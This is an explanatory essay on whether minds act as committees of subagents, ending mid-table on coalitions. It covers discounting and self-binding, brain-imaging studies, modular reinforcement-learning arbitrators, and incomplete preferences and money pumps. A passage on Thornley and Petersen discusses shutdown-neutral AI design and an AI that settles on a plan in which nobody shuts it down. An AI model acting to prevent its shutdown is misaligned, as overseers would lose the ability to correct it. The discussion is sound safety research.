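In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz explained reversals with a single agent who values things differently at different times. His account predicts the same choices between 60 and 100 as Ainslie's. If subagents add anything to the explanation, it should show up in what people do about their future choices.

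People do restrict their own future choices. Gamblers bring only the cash they are willing to lose and tell their friends not to lend them more, whatever they say later. Shefrin and Thaler don't think changing tastes alone justify this. They describe a man who, at three in the afternoon, wants fish for dinner but knows he will want meat by dinner time. This gives him no reason to favor his afternoon preference. They contrast him with a man who always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and the kitchen smells good, and who knows he would do better to phone in his order at three o'clock.

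This is a good argument about what is rational, but it doesn't defeat Strotz's account as an explanation of behaviour. The man at three o'clock wants fish at dinner, and he does the shopping, so he can act on his preference before dinner whether or not it is right. The same goes for the woman with the 60 and the 100. Ten days ahead, she expects to end up with the 60, worth 10 to her now, when she would rather have the 100, worth 13.3. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as 3.3 to have the 60 removed as an option, while an exponential discounter would give up nothing.

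Self-binding is therefore good evidence against a single agent with one consistent ranking of its options, but much weaker evidence against a single agent whose ranking changes. It supports describing that agent as several players who move at different times. The earlier player predicts what the later one will do, gives something up to limit the later one's options, and may find that the later one has looked for a way around the limits. The same happens between a firm's owners and their sales department. Changing tastes alone don't lead to self-binding. Someone who wants tea in the morning and coffee after lunch has no reason to hide the coffee, because in the morning they don't mind that they will drink it later.

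Finding two standards at work at the same moment would be stronger evidence of subagents. A smoker who lights a cigarette and throws the rest of the packet away could still be a single hyperbolic discounter, who has a reason for both acts because this cigarette is immediate and the others are not. Someone might also pay to keep cake out of the house even though she would have resisted it. In 2001, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed how to describe her as a single agent with consistent preferences over sets of options, who dislikes temptation because resisting it is unpleasant.

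A change of taste can't explain the man in the restaurant if he judges that he is ordering too much *while he orders*, because his judgement and his choice then conflict at the same moment. Shefrin and Thaler call this incoherence, as opposed to a change over time. But what people say about such moments is poor evidence, because a man may say "I shouldn't" out of politeness or because he knows he will regret it tomorrow.

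### One value signal or two

Brain scanning could provide evidence that people's choices and self-reports could not. In 2004, Samuel McClure and others used fMRI to record the brain activity of 14 people as they chose between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger one later. The sums ranged from 5 to 40 dollars, the dates ranged from the same day to six weeks later, and the two dates in each choice were at least two weeks apart. Each person received one of the rewards they had chosen.

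The ventral striatum and parts of the medial prefrontal cortex were more active when one of the options was money today. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active in every choice, and more so in difficult ones. When people could have money today but still chose to wait, this second group of areas was more active than the first. McClure and his colleagues concluded that β and δ belonged to separate systems, an impatient one that responds mainly to immediate rewards and a patient one that can weigh distant ones. *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the result to thirsty people choosing between amounts of juice or water with delays of minutes.

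A simpler explanation is that the first group of areas tracks value alone. Most people value money today more than the same money in a month, so areas that track value would also respond more to immediate money. McClure's team tried to rule this out by removing the estimated effect of value, but they assumed that everyone discounted at 7.5 per cent a week.

In *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice* (2007), Kable and Glimcher instead estimated a discount rate for each of the ten people they scanned. People chose between a fixed sum at once and a delayed sum that varied in amount and delay. For the woman in our example, 100 dollars is worth 40 with a delay of three days and 16.7 with a delay of ten. An area that responded only to immediate rewards would respond the same way to both delayed rewards. Kable and Glimcher found that activity in the ventral striatum,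 medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex tracked how much the delayed reward was worth to the person choosing. The 2004 study had assigned these areas to the impatient system.

This result rules out a strict version of the two-system view. A milder version, in which the impatient system gives distant rewards some weight but too little, could still be true. Kable and Glimcher also found evidence against the hyperbolic account in a 2010 experiment. When they added 60 days to both options, people were about as impatient as before. People seemed to discount from the soonest reward on offer, whenever that was. If this is generally true of choices about money, the reversal at the start of this section is less common than the formula implies.

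Later reviews have mostly favoured a single system of value. *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity* (Gell, Langner and colleagues, 2024) combined 46 studies of discounting and found that impulsive choices and subjective value were associated with largely the same areas, including the ventral striatum. It found no area consistently associated with patient choices.

*A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting* (Lakhani, Souther and colleagues, 2026) covered 80 studies with 3,235 participants. Of the studies that looked for activity related to subjective value, 62.5 per cent reported a peak near the same point in the striatum. Comparisons between impulsive and patient choices were far less consistent. Patient choices showed a cluster in the motor cortex, but probably because most of the studies behind it had people choose the later reward with the right middle finger.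 Twenty studies looked for areas more active in impulsive choices and found none, and fifteen found none for patient choices. Only two looked for activity related to value and found none.

Kable co-wrote this meta-analysis, so it comes from one side of the dispute. Its method also considers only where effects occur, not how large they are. It did find that an area in the left ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded consistently to the presence of an immediate reward, though this result came from only nine studies. The lateral frontal areas that McClure's team had linked to patience responded mainly to doing the task and to its difficulty.

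A single value signal fits Ainslie's account well, because that account uses only one discount curve. It counts against locating the doer in the striatum and the planner in the lateral prefrontal cortex. But it doesn't show that only one system controls behaviour, because two systems could use the same signal and still select different actions, just as two departments of a firm can read the same accounts and disagree about what to do.

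Testing whether self-control is separate from valuation requires disrupting one and checking whether the other changes. In 2010, Bernd Figner and others used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the lateral prefrontal cortex. When they disrupted the left side, people chose immediate rewards more often, but their choices between two delayed rewards and their ratings of how attractive the rewards were didn't change. A single agent whose tastes had shifted should have rated the immediate rewards more highly. These people apparently valued the options as before but became worse at acting on that valuation when money was available immediately. The left lateral prefrontal cortex may therefore help settle conflicts between waiting and taking the money, but the experiment gives no sign that it has its own preference for either.

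## A simulated animal with a separate learner for each need

Economists had to assume that the planner and the doers existed, and brain scans haven't settled whether they do. In a simulation, researchers can build the same animal with and without separate parts, compare the two versions more directly, and read each part's goal in the code.

Zack Dulberg and others simulated two kinds of animal in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). Both had to maintain homeostasis, which means keeping several bodily variables, such as water and blood sugar, close to healthy levels. One kind had a single learner with a reward that combined all its needs. The other used modular reinforcement learning, in which several learners with different rewards share one body. It had a learner for each need and an arbitrator that turned the learners' scores into one action.

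### Four needs on a grid

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version with four needs. The animal moved around a grid where four resources were concentrated at the corners of a square, ten steps apart. It could see the resources in the nine squares around it and sense its four internal levels. Each level started at 0.5, had a target of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. Staying where one resource was plentiful raised the matching level while the other three ran down. Too much of a resource was as bad as too little. The animal had one life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

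Each learner was a neural network that scored every possible move by estimating the reward that would follow. In the modular animal, the arbitrator added the four learners' scores for each move and picked the move with the highest total. Both animals had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, so the modular one didn't perform better because it had more of them. Its learners also all received the same full view, so none had simpler input to learn from.

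Reinforcement learners usually have to spend some time acting at random, because a learner that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one. Dulberg and colleagues varied this random period from 1 step to 10,000. The single learner did better with a longer period. The modular animal hardly needed one, and with a single random step it did at least as well as the best single learners. They suggest that the learners explore for one another, so that when hunger drives the animal to the food corner, the thirst learner also learns what is there, though it would never have sent the animal there itself.

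In the other main test, the researchers held one of the four levels at 20 from halfway through the animal's life. The modular animal kept its other three levels steady, but the single learner's were disrupted and didn't clearly recover.

Part of this second result may come from how the researchers combined the rewards. The single learner earned a reward whenever its total drive fell, and the formula for the drive was

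$$D = \sqrt{d_1^4 + d_2^4 + d_3^4 + d_4^4},$$

where each $d$ is the distance of one level from its target. Suppose that one level moves from 3 away to 2 away while the others are on target. The drive falls from 9 to 4, for a reward of 5. But if another level is stuck at 20, which is 15 away from its target, the same improvement lowers the drive only from 225.18 to 225.04, for a reward of 0.14. A separate learner for the improving level still earns 5, because its drive is just $d^2$ for its own level. The stuck level therefore drowned out the single learner's other rewards at the moment it most needed to relearn. A single learner whose reward simply added up the four values of $d^2$ wouldn't have had this problem, and the 2022 experiments didn't include one.

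In other ways the comparison was fair to the single learner or even favored it, since Dulberg and colleagues tuned the settings for the single learner and then used the same ones for the modular animal. But the single learner was a standard design from 2013, and they mention but did not test more sophisticated ways to explore, such as a bonus for trying new things.

### More needs, and later work

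The 2022 team predicted that the modular animal's advantages would grow with the number of needs. The 2023 simulations covered a wider range of environments and support this prediction, since the modular animals coped well as the number of conflicting needs increased. According to supporting analyses, they coped well and were robust to change because of their built-in exploration and a more efficient way of representing the world.

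*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) uses the example of a rabbit on a grid of 25 squares to show how each added need multiplies the situations a single learner must handle. A rabbit that only has to reach a given spot can be in 25 situations. Adding a wolf that can be on any square makes 625, and adding food makes 15,625. If one learner only avoided the wolf and another only found food, each would face 625 situations. In the 2022 experiment, though, each learner still received information about all four needs and had to learn what it could ignore.

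Later work has supported modular designs in general more than this one. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (2024) found that an undivided agent needed much more training than a modular one to learn to navigate. But its modules were stages of one calculation, such as forming a belief about the situation and then valuing the options, so none had a need of its own. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) credits a modular approach with keeping several needs in balance. Each part learns its own behaviour from its own share of the reward. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents Dulberg's animals as an extension of the older theory, in which an animal has one combined reward. That theory is still used, for instance in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic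 reinforcement learning*.

The 2023 paper suggests that the benefits of modularity may explain why people have so often described themselves as having multiple selves. That is a lot to infer from a simulated animal. The simulations show that separate learners can be a good design, so evolution could have favored them, but they don't show that it did.

### Eat, drink or find a melon

The learners share one body, so what the animal does depends on how the arbitrator combines their scores. Suppose an animal can eat grain, drink water or look for a melon, which provides some food and some water. The hunger learner scores these options 10, 0 and 6, and the thirst learner scores them 0, 10 and 6.

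If the arbitrator adds the scores, the animal goes for the melon, which gets 12, while the grain and the water get 10 each. If the arbitrator follows only the strongest single demand, as in Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney's proposal for the basal ganglia, the animal goes for the grain or the water instead.

Adding the scores works only if both learners use the same scale. Suppose another programmer wrote the hunger learner and made all its rewards ten times larger. Its scores are now 100, 0 and 60. It ranks the options as before, and the melon still scores 60% as much as the grain, but the grain now wins by 100 to 66. If the rewards were only 1.5 times larger, the grain and the melon would tie, and with any larger multiple the hunger learner's first choice would win.

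| How the arbitrator combines the scores | Original scores | Hunger's scores multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds them | Melon (12) | Grain (100) |
| Follows the strongest demand | Grain or water (10 each) | Grain (100) |
| Gives 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second | Three-way tie (2 each) | Three-way tie (2 each) |
| Multiplies them | Melon (36) | Melon (360) |

Points for rank are unaffected by the change of scale, but they discard too much information about how strongly each learner prefers one option to another. The result would be the same three-way tie whether each learner scored the melon at 1 or 9.

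Multiplying the learners' scores makes the animal's choice depend on where each learner's zero point is. If a learner gets a little extra reward on every step of an endless life, all its scores rise by the same amount and its preferences don't change. Suppose this adds 10 to each of hunger's original scores, making them 20, 10 and 16. The products are now 0 for the grain, 100 for the water and 96 for the melon, so the animal drinks the water instead of eating the melon, even though neither learner's preferences have changed.

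Simpkins and Isbell demonstrated the problem of scale with their rabbit. One learner found food, the other avoided the wolf, and the arbitrator added their scores. When the researchers multiplied the wolf-avoiding learner's rewards by ten, the rabbit did worse, even though each learner's own task was unchanged.

The simulated animals in Dulberg's 2022 paper avoided the problem because all four needs had the same target, starting level and reward formula. The paper suggests that a brain may not compare its needs in a common currency, and offers separate learners as an alternative. But an arbitrator that adds scores also needs a common currency, although it uses it later, when comparing actions rather than when computing rewards.

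### Why no arbitrator can be perfect

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of turning voters' rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Sooraj Bhat, Charles Isbell and Michael Mateas applied his theorem in 2006 to learners with different goals that share a body. In this version, the learners are the voters and the arbitrator is the voting system. Simpkins and Isbell list five conditions for an ideal arbitrator:

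- It works for any set of learners, whatever their preferences.
- If every learner prefers the same action, it picks that action.
- Its choice between two actions depends only on how the learners regard those two, not on what else is available.
- Changing the scale of one learner's scores doesn't change its choice.
- No single learner always gets its way.

No arbitrator can meet all five conditions if there are three or more actions. The theorem holds only if a change of scale includes moving the zero point. Otherwise, an arbitrator that multiplies positive scores together would meet all five.

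An arbitrator can ignore differences in scale by first rescaling each learner's scores to run from 0 to 1. The melon then gets 0.6 from each learner, and its total of 1.2 beats the water's 1. Suppose a banquet is added, which the hunger learner scores at 100 and the thirst learner at 0. The melon's rescaled hunger score drops to 0.06 and its total to 0.66, below the water's 1. This arbitrator breaks the third condition, because its ranking of melon and water changed even though neither learner's original scores for them did.

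Any arbitrator has to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions, but it can still be a good arbitrator. A designer who knows which animals and needs to expect can often choose a condition that is harmless to drop. Adding the scores gives up the fourth condition, which does no harm if one person writes all the learners and keeps their scales comparable. Committees sometimes let each member veto an action instead.

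Simpkins and Isbell, following a suggestion by Bhat and colleagues, in effect make the arbitrator a dictator. It is itself a learner, rewarded for how well the whole animal is doing. The rabbit's arbitrator gets 1 for finding food, 0.5 for each step on which the rabbit avoids the wolf without eating, and 0 for meeting the wolf. It does not use the sizes of the other learners' scores. It learns which learner to put in charge in each situation, and the rabbit makes the move that learner scores highest. When the wolf is close, for example, the learner that avoids it takes over. With this arbitrator, multiplying the wolf learner's rewards by ten made no difference to the rabbit's results.

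This approach requires someone to write down what is good for the whole rabbit, which separate learners seemed to make unnecessary. The arbitrator may also have to track all 15,625 situations, though it still has less to learn than a single learner would. It chooses between two learners instead of four moves, so its table would have 31,250 entries instead of 62,500. With an arbitrator like this, the animal in our example could also never go for the melon, because the arbitrator can only choose which learner to put in charge, and neither ranks the melon first.

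### Learners that expect to be in charge

Adding scores can go badly wrong even when their scales match, because each score depends on what the animal will do next. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) studied agents made of "subagents" with separate rewards and an arbitrator that adds their scores. They found that the result depends on whose future choices each learner uses to calculate its scores.

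In Q-learning, the most common method, a learner scores an action by assuming that it will make the best choices for itself from then on. This is reasonable if the learner alone controls the body, but here it shares control with the other learners.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example like the story of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between food and water. Suppose a donkey stands between hay, worth 10 to its hunger learner, and water, worth 8 to its thirst learner. It can reach only one, and each step of delay reduces the value by 10 per cent.

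| | Go to the hay | Go to the water | Stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger learner | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Thirst learner | 0 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 16.2 |

The hunger learner gives staying put a score of 9, calculated as if the donkey will go to the hay on the next step. The thirst learner gives it 7.2, calculated as if the donkey will go to the water. The donkey can't do both, but the arbitrator adds the two scores, and the donkey stays where it is. This repeats on every step until it starves. Buridan's donkey had two equally good options, so a coin toss would have saved it. Here the hay is clearly better than the water, and a coin toss wouldn't help because staying put scores higher than both.

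The Sarsa algorithm fixes this by training each learner on what the donkey actually does next. As long as the donkey stays put, neither learner gets any reward, so their scores for staying fall until going to the hay has the highest total. Once the donkey reliably goes to the hay, the hunger learner scores staying for one more step at 9 and the thirst learner scores it at 0, which is less than the total of 10 for going at once. Russell and Zimdars show that Sarsa learners lead to the best behaviour for the whole agent, provided that its reward is the sum of the learners' rewards.

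Laroche and colleagues prove a similar result for learners that predict the arbitrator's choices, but only if every learner has all the relevant information. A hunger learner that can't sense the water level can't predict when the donkey will go off to drink. This is a real limitation, because one of the main attractions of the design was that each learner needed to handle only a small part of the world. It may matter less in practice. They tested the method on a game like *Pac-Man*, with 75 possible fruit locations, a separate learner for each, and two ghosts to avoid. Each learner received only the player's position and whether its own fruit was still there. Learners that predicted the arbitrator's choices still played almost perfectly. Learners that assumed they would control all future moves sent the player to the middle of the maze, where it stood still until a ghost came close.

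Those learners also played well if they discounted future rewards heavily. If each step of delay halves a reward's value, the donkey's staying put is worth 5 + 4 = 9, so it goes to the hay. Dulberg's 2022 animals used Q-learning with this same discount rate, which the researchers had chosen because it suited the single learner. It may also have kept the modular animals from getting stuck. At this rate, a reward ten steps away, the distance between neighbouring corners, was worth about a thousandth of its full value, so these animals are a poor guide to how separate learners would handle long plans.

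### One animal or four advisers?

Dulberg and colleagues wanted all four levels to stay near 5, but that overall aim is theirs, so it doesn't make the four learners parts of one agent. If the researchers stopped caring about the fourth level and left the code alone, the animal would still look for the fourth resource. The arbitrator doesn't have the aim either, since it only adds the learners' outputs.

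The learners do share a body, and *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* gives this as the reason modules have a common set of actions, while each can have its own reward and its own view of the world. A better reason to call the animal one agent is that we can predict what it does by assuming it wants all its needs met. For example, it heads for water when its water runs low. If the learners use Sarsa and see everything, this description is as good as it can be, because the animal does whatever is best for the sum of their rewards. Describing the learners then explains how the animal works but doesn't improve the prediction.

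The donkey that starves between hay and water is better evidence for separate parts. Neither learner ranks staying put first, and a single agent that valued hay or water would stay only if it somehow expected to reach both on the next step. The behaviour is easy to explain if there are two learners and each expects to be in charge. Correcting this mistake in the learners also makes the donkey easier to describe as a single agent.

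Each learner applies its own standard even when this is bad for the animal. The hunger learner can keep giving the grain its highest score while the animal is dying of thirst. While still learning, it also changes its scores when the old route to food stops working. But it only reports scores, so "advisors", the term Laroche and colleagues use for such learners, seems about right.

The hunger learner has no deliberate preference, because it only estimates the results of each option, and the arbitrator compares the options and chooses. If we switched off the other three learners, the animal would always take the option that hunger scored highest, and the same scores would then amount to a deliberate preference. This works best if hunger is a Q-learner, because its scores are already calculated as if it chose every action. A Sarsa learner would first have to relearn its scores, because they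 are estimates of what happens when the learners share control.

The learners also don't learn to exaggerate their scores. In the melon example, the hunger learner could get the grain, worth 10 to it, instead of the melon, worth 6, by reporting a score of 13 for the grain. But training corrects each score towards the reward that follows, so it would remove the extra 3 as an error. If the programmer instead let the learner choose what to report and rewarded it for the food that resulted, it could learn to exaggerate. Its reports would then be actions it chose to get food at the other learners' expense, which would make it a much stronger candidate for a subagent.

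## Committees of subagents and incomplete preferences

An arbitrator that gives every learner a veto doesn't need the learners to use the same scale, because multiplying a learner's scores by ten can't turn an objection into an approval. Such an arbitrator also avoids Arrow's theorem, but only by leaving some pairs of options unranked. Economists call such preferences incomplete. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth (2019) argued that a group of subagents can have incomplete preferences without wasting anything, and that these preferences aren't a defect.

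Wentworth pointed out that a system without a utility function can still be safe from money pumps, which are series of trades that leave it with what it started with and less money. A utility function gives each option a number, and a system that has one always prefers the option with the higher number. The usual argument for describing a system as a single agent with a utility function is that any other system can be exploited. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility function, and he will pay a cent for each swap until he is back where he started and three cents poorer. Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines arguments of this type as those which conclude that an otherwise rational person would pay for something he could have kept for free, even though he knew in advance which choices he would face.

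### The pizza depends on which offer came first

Suppose two people share a pizza and a waiter offers to swap it for another. They accept only if neither objects, and each objects to any pizza she likes less than the one they have. This is a variant of Wentworth's example.

| | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Anchovy | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 3 |

If they have anchovy, they accept either pepperoni or mushroom. Once they have pepperoni, the first member blocks mushroom, because she would fall from 3 to 2. Once they have mushroom, the second member blocks pepperoni for the same reason. So they end up with whichever of the two the waiter offered first.

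The waiter can't pump money out of them. No swap they accept leaves either member worse off, so no series of swaps can return them to their original pizza with less money.

The committee's lack of preference between pepperoni and mushroom is different from finding them equally good. Suppose the cook puts better cheese on the pepperoni and raises its values to (3.1, 2.1). Someone who found the two pizzas equally good would now prefer the pepperoni, but a committee that has mushroom still refuses to switch, because the second member would fall from 3 to 2.1. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, illustrates the same test with more valuable goods. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one is enough to make you prefer it, but adding a dollar to a Fabergé egg probably won't help you choose between the egg and your long-lost wedding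 album if you couldn't already.

The test also shows why no utility function fits the committee's preferences. Mushroom is unranked against both versions of the pepperoni, so a utility function would have to give all three pizzas the same value. But then the two pepperonis would be equal, even though both members prefer the one with better cheese.

We could still list the pizzas from worst to best in an order that respects every preference the committee has, such as anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. But anchovy, mushroom, pepperoni would work just as well. Wentworth objects that such a list treats the missing preference between pepperoni and mushroom as a hidden one, when the committee actually prefers to keep whichever of the two it has. If the committee has anchovy and is offered both of the others at once, it should swap under his rule, but the vetoes don't determine which pizza it takes.

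### Several utility functions in place of one

Wentworth claims that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite list of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The smallest committee that works has as many members as the ordering has dimensions, which can be far fewer than the number of unranked options. For example, four pizzas worth (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1) are all unranked against one another, and two members are enough. With an infinite list, the committee may need infinitely many members.

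His argument covers only options whose results are certain, and he called the extension to uncertain ones "a wide-open problem". Part of it had already been solved. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, studied preferences over lotteries, such as a pizza that is pepperoni with probability one half and otherwise mushroom. They proved that, under certain conditions, there is a set U of utility functions such that a lottery p is at least as good as a lottery q exactly when

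$$\sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \;\ge\; \sum_x q(x)\,u(x) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

In other words, p is at least as good as q if every member of an imaginary committee expects at least as much from it. The preferences have to meet four conditions:

- Every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- If p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change how they compare.
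- Small changes in the probabilities don't cause sudden reversals, so a ranking that holds all the way along a converging series of lotteries also holds at its limit.

The prizes must also form a compact metric space, as any finite menu does. These conditions are close to the usual axioms of expected utility theory, except that they don't require every pair to be ranked. If we add that requirement, a single utility function is enough. Karni and Vierø open a paper on incomplete preferences with a remark by von Neumann and Morgenstern, the theory's founders, who thought it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither choose between two options nor call them equally desirable.

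The result doesn't extend to every set of options. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) shows that a standard continuity condition guarantees a suitable set of utility functions when the space of options has countably many dimensions, but not when it has uncountably many. This exception hardly matters for simple choices, such as which pizza to order.

The theorem describes a ranking but doesn't include a rule for acting on it. One possible rule is to keep your current option whenever a new one is unranked relative to it, and most of the later dispute is about whether this rule is good.

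### What the members gain by promising in advance

Four years later, Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that part of his argument was wrong. Soares retells their conversation in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*.

Suppose the committee is about to get one of two offers, each equally likely. One gives the first member 10 and costs the second 1, and the other does the reverse. If both keep their vetoes, somebody blocks whichever offer arrives, and both get 0. If they agree beforehand to let either offer through, each can expect

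$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 4.5.$$

Soares's version has gains of a million dollars and losses of one dollar, which makes the vetoes look even sillier. Each member compares only her own possible gain with her own possible loss, so nobody has to compare utilities between members.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell apply this to a committee choosing pizza. In our example, when ordinary pepperoni is swapped for mushroom, the first member loses 1 unit of utility and the second gains 1. When mushroom is swapped for the improved pepperoni, the first gains 1.1 and the second loses 0.9. The committee blocks both swaps. If it allowed both and they happened equally often, each member would gain 0.1 for every pair of swaps, since together they turn ordinary pepperoni into improved pepperoni.

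One offer may come more often than the other. Suppose the members expect 20 chances to make the first swap and 40 to make the second, each on a different evening.

| Swaps allowed | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| All 20 of the first kind and all 40 of the second | +24 | −16 |
| All 20 of the first kind and half of the second | +2 | +2 |

The second member would refuse the full exchange, so Wentworth and Lorell propose randomising. The first member permanently gives up her veto over the first swap, and a coin toss decides whether the second member gives up hers over the second swap. On average the committee then makes 20 swaps of each kind, and both members gain.

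The committee now has a utility function whichever way the coin falls. If the second member loses her veto, the committee ranks improved pepperoni above mushroom, mushroom above ordinary pepperoni, and anchovy last. If she keeps it, improved pepperoni and mushroom remain unranked, but the committee now prefers both to everything else, so a utility function can give them the same number. Before, the committee had no utility function because mushroom was unranked against two pizzas, one of which was clearly better than the other. Wentworth and Lorell argue that wherever this pattern exists, some contract lets the committee end up with the better option more often and the worse one less often. Members who keep signing such contracts stop only when the pattern is gone, and the committee then acts as a single utility maximiser.

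The contract doesn't determine whose utility function the committee will have. A committee that allows both of Soares's offers acts as if it were maximising the sum of its members' utilities, but it would act the same way if one member's utility counted up to ten times as much as the other's. The members have to bargain over the weights, and if the bargaining fails they may get no contract.

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch and list several gaps in it. If the second member expects 40 chances for the second swap and the first expects only 10, there may be no probability that both like, although they could also bet on who is right. The members also care about future evenings when they sign the contract but ignore them when they judge a swap, which is strange. Wentworth and Lorell think this makes sense if something else, such as a designer or evolution, sets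 the preferences in advance.

A further assumption is that the committee should judge a contract by the chances it gives of each outcome. Suppose a coin decides between ordinary pepperoni on heads and ordinary mushroom on tails. A second gamble gives improved mushroom, worth (2.1, 3.1), on heads and improved pepperoni on tails. However the coin lands, the committee has no ranking between the pizzas the two gambles give. One principle therefore permits it to have no preference between the gambles, but a rival principle requires it to prefer the second, which offers the same chances of better pizzas. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the rival principle, which helps Wentworth and Lorell. Expected utilities also favor the second gamble, which is worth 2.6 to each member, compared with 2.5 for the first.

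### A single planner doesn't need the contract

Thornley had a practical reason to resist this conclusion. He hopes designers can build an AI that leaves some futures unranked, including futures in which people shut it down at different times, so that it has no reason to prevent shutdown. If agents with incomplete preferences tend to complete them, this safeguard would disappear over time.

He argues that agents are under less pressure to complete their preferences than people assume. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent maximises expected utility if its preferences meet certain axioms, including completeness. They didn't prove that an agent that violates the axioms will lose money. Writers on AI have cited other results for that claim, but some aren't about such losses, some constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences, and one assumes completeness.

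An agent that chose arbitrarily between unranked options could do badly. It might trade the improved pepperoni for mushroom, and then the mushroom for ordinary pepperoni. Thornley suggests that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then refuse the ordinary pepperoni after giving up the improved one. He shows that this policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do at each later step.

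Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops this into a general rule for choosing plans. The agent considers every plan it could still carry out, rejects any that is worse than another, and picks freely from the rest, with a tie-break that respects its earlier rejections. Suppose it has ordinary pepperoni and knows that it can swap this for mushroom and then the mushroom for improved pepperoni. Keeping the ordinary pepperoni is worse than ending up with the improved pepperoni, so the agent makes the first swap. It may then keep the mushroom or make the second swap. Either way, it avoids the loss that Wentworth and Lorell identified, without ranking mushroom against improved pepperoni. Petersen proves that agents following this rule avoid both sure losses and missed gains, even in many situations where outcomes are uncertain.

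He also considers whether a long series of choices might force the agent to behave as if its preferences were complete. He argues that this doesn't happen when the agent can foresee its possible choices. When options it had never considered turn up later, its earlier decisions can constrain it, but only to a limited extent. If the options fall into several groups, and no option in one group can be compared with any option in another, the agent can still choose arbitrarily among at least one option from each group.

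Wentworth was not convinced. He thinks the agent chooses a plan at the beginning and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences, so its preferences are just completed all at once. Petersen gives the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay before it set off.

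We can't settle this disagreement by watching the mule choose once. If we could put it back at the start a hundred times, it would sometimes go to the hay and sometimes to the water. If it still sometimes went to the water after we added a little more hay, we would have good evidence that its preferences were incomplete. Wentworth's point matters more when only the first choice counts, as might be the case for an AI that has already picked a plan in which nobody shuts it down.

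### A committee has to trust its members

Petersen's rule suits a single planner better than a committee. To get from ordinary to improved pepperoni, the committee has to swap to mushroom first. That swap takes the first member from 3 to 2, and she recovers only if the second member allows the next swap. But the second member now has her favourite pizza, worth 3, and the next swap would leave her with 2.1, so she will veto it if she still can. The first member can foresee this, so she won't allow the first swap without a promise she can rely on.

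Soares's offers create the same problem. Before the members know which offer will come, both want to allow it. Once it arrives, the member who would lose 1 prefers to block it.

Repetition can make such a promise enforce itself. Suppose that a new pair of offers comes up every week, and that either member's refusal ends the arrangement for good. Breaking the promise saves 1 now and loses 4.5 a week from next week. Even a member who valued each gain 80 per cent less for every week she had to wait would keep her word, because

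$$4.5 \times (0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + \dots) \approx 1.1,$$

which is slightly more than 1. Ainslie's bargain between a person's present and future selves depends on a similar fear of losing later cooperation.

This can't work if the choice comes only once. Two castaways might agree to toss a coin for the only place on a boat, but the loser has a strong reason to break the agreement, and the winner will never be back to return the favor.

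Enforcement of this kind also requires members that can remember what the others did, predict what they will do and respond to it. Countries and firms can do this, but many supposed parts of an agent can't. The hunger learner in the simulated animal only reports scores, and nothing in its training would teach it to keep a promise to the thirst learner. In Soares's dialogue, Wentworth makes the same point about biology when he says that no argument will convince the pancreas and the thalamus to start trading energy on the side. Soares agrees that many existing systems are better at avoiding sure losses than at taking sure gains. He expects advanced AI systems to be good at both, because they would look for ways to make the deals.

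An outsider can also impose the contract. The owners of a firm can take away a department's veto even if the departments don't trust each other. Evolution could likewise have built a brain that trades off two needs at a fixed rate, without any negotiation between them. In both cases, the move towards a single utility function comes from the committee's designer, so it isn't evidence that the members are sophisticated enough to make deals.

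### Coalitions that every part gains by joining

So far the members have had no choice about belonging to the committee. Richard Ngo has worked on the related problem of when subagents would do better by forming a larger agent than by acting alone. With Lee and colleagues, he used the model in which a glutton and an ascetic, each a probability distribution over outcomes, combine into one agent. Such a combination always exists, but the subagents don't always benefit from it.

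To measure whether a part gains, they take the logarithm of the probability that the part gives to each outcome and average it over the outcomes that the whole brings about. The part gains if this average is higher than when it acts alone. By this standard, both the glutton and the ascetic lose by combining. The glutton's score falls from −1.04 to −1.16, and the ascetic's falls from −1.05 to −1.15.

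Suppose instead that two parts largely agree about how to spend a free hour.

| | Walk | Read | Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Second part | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| The two combined, with equal weights | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

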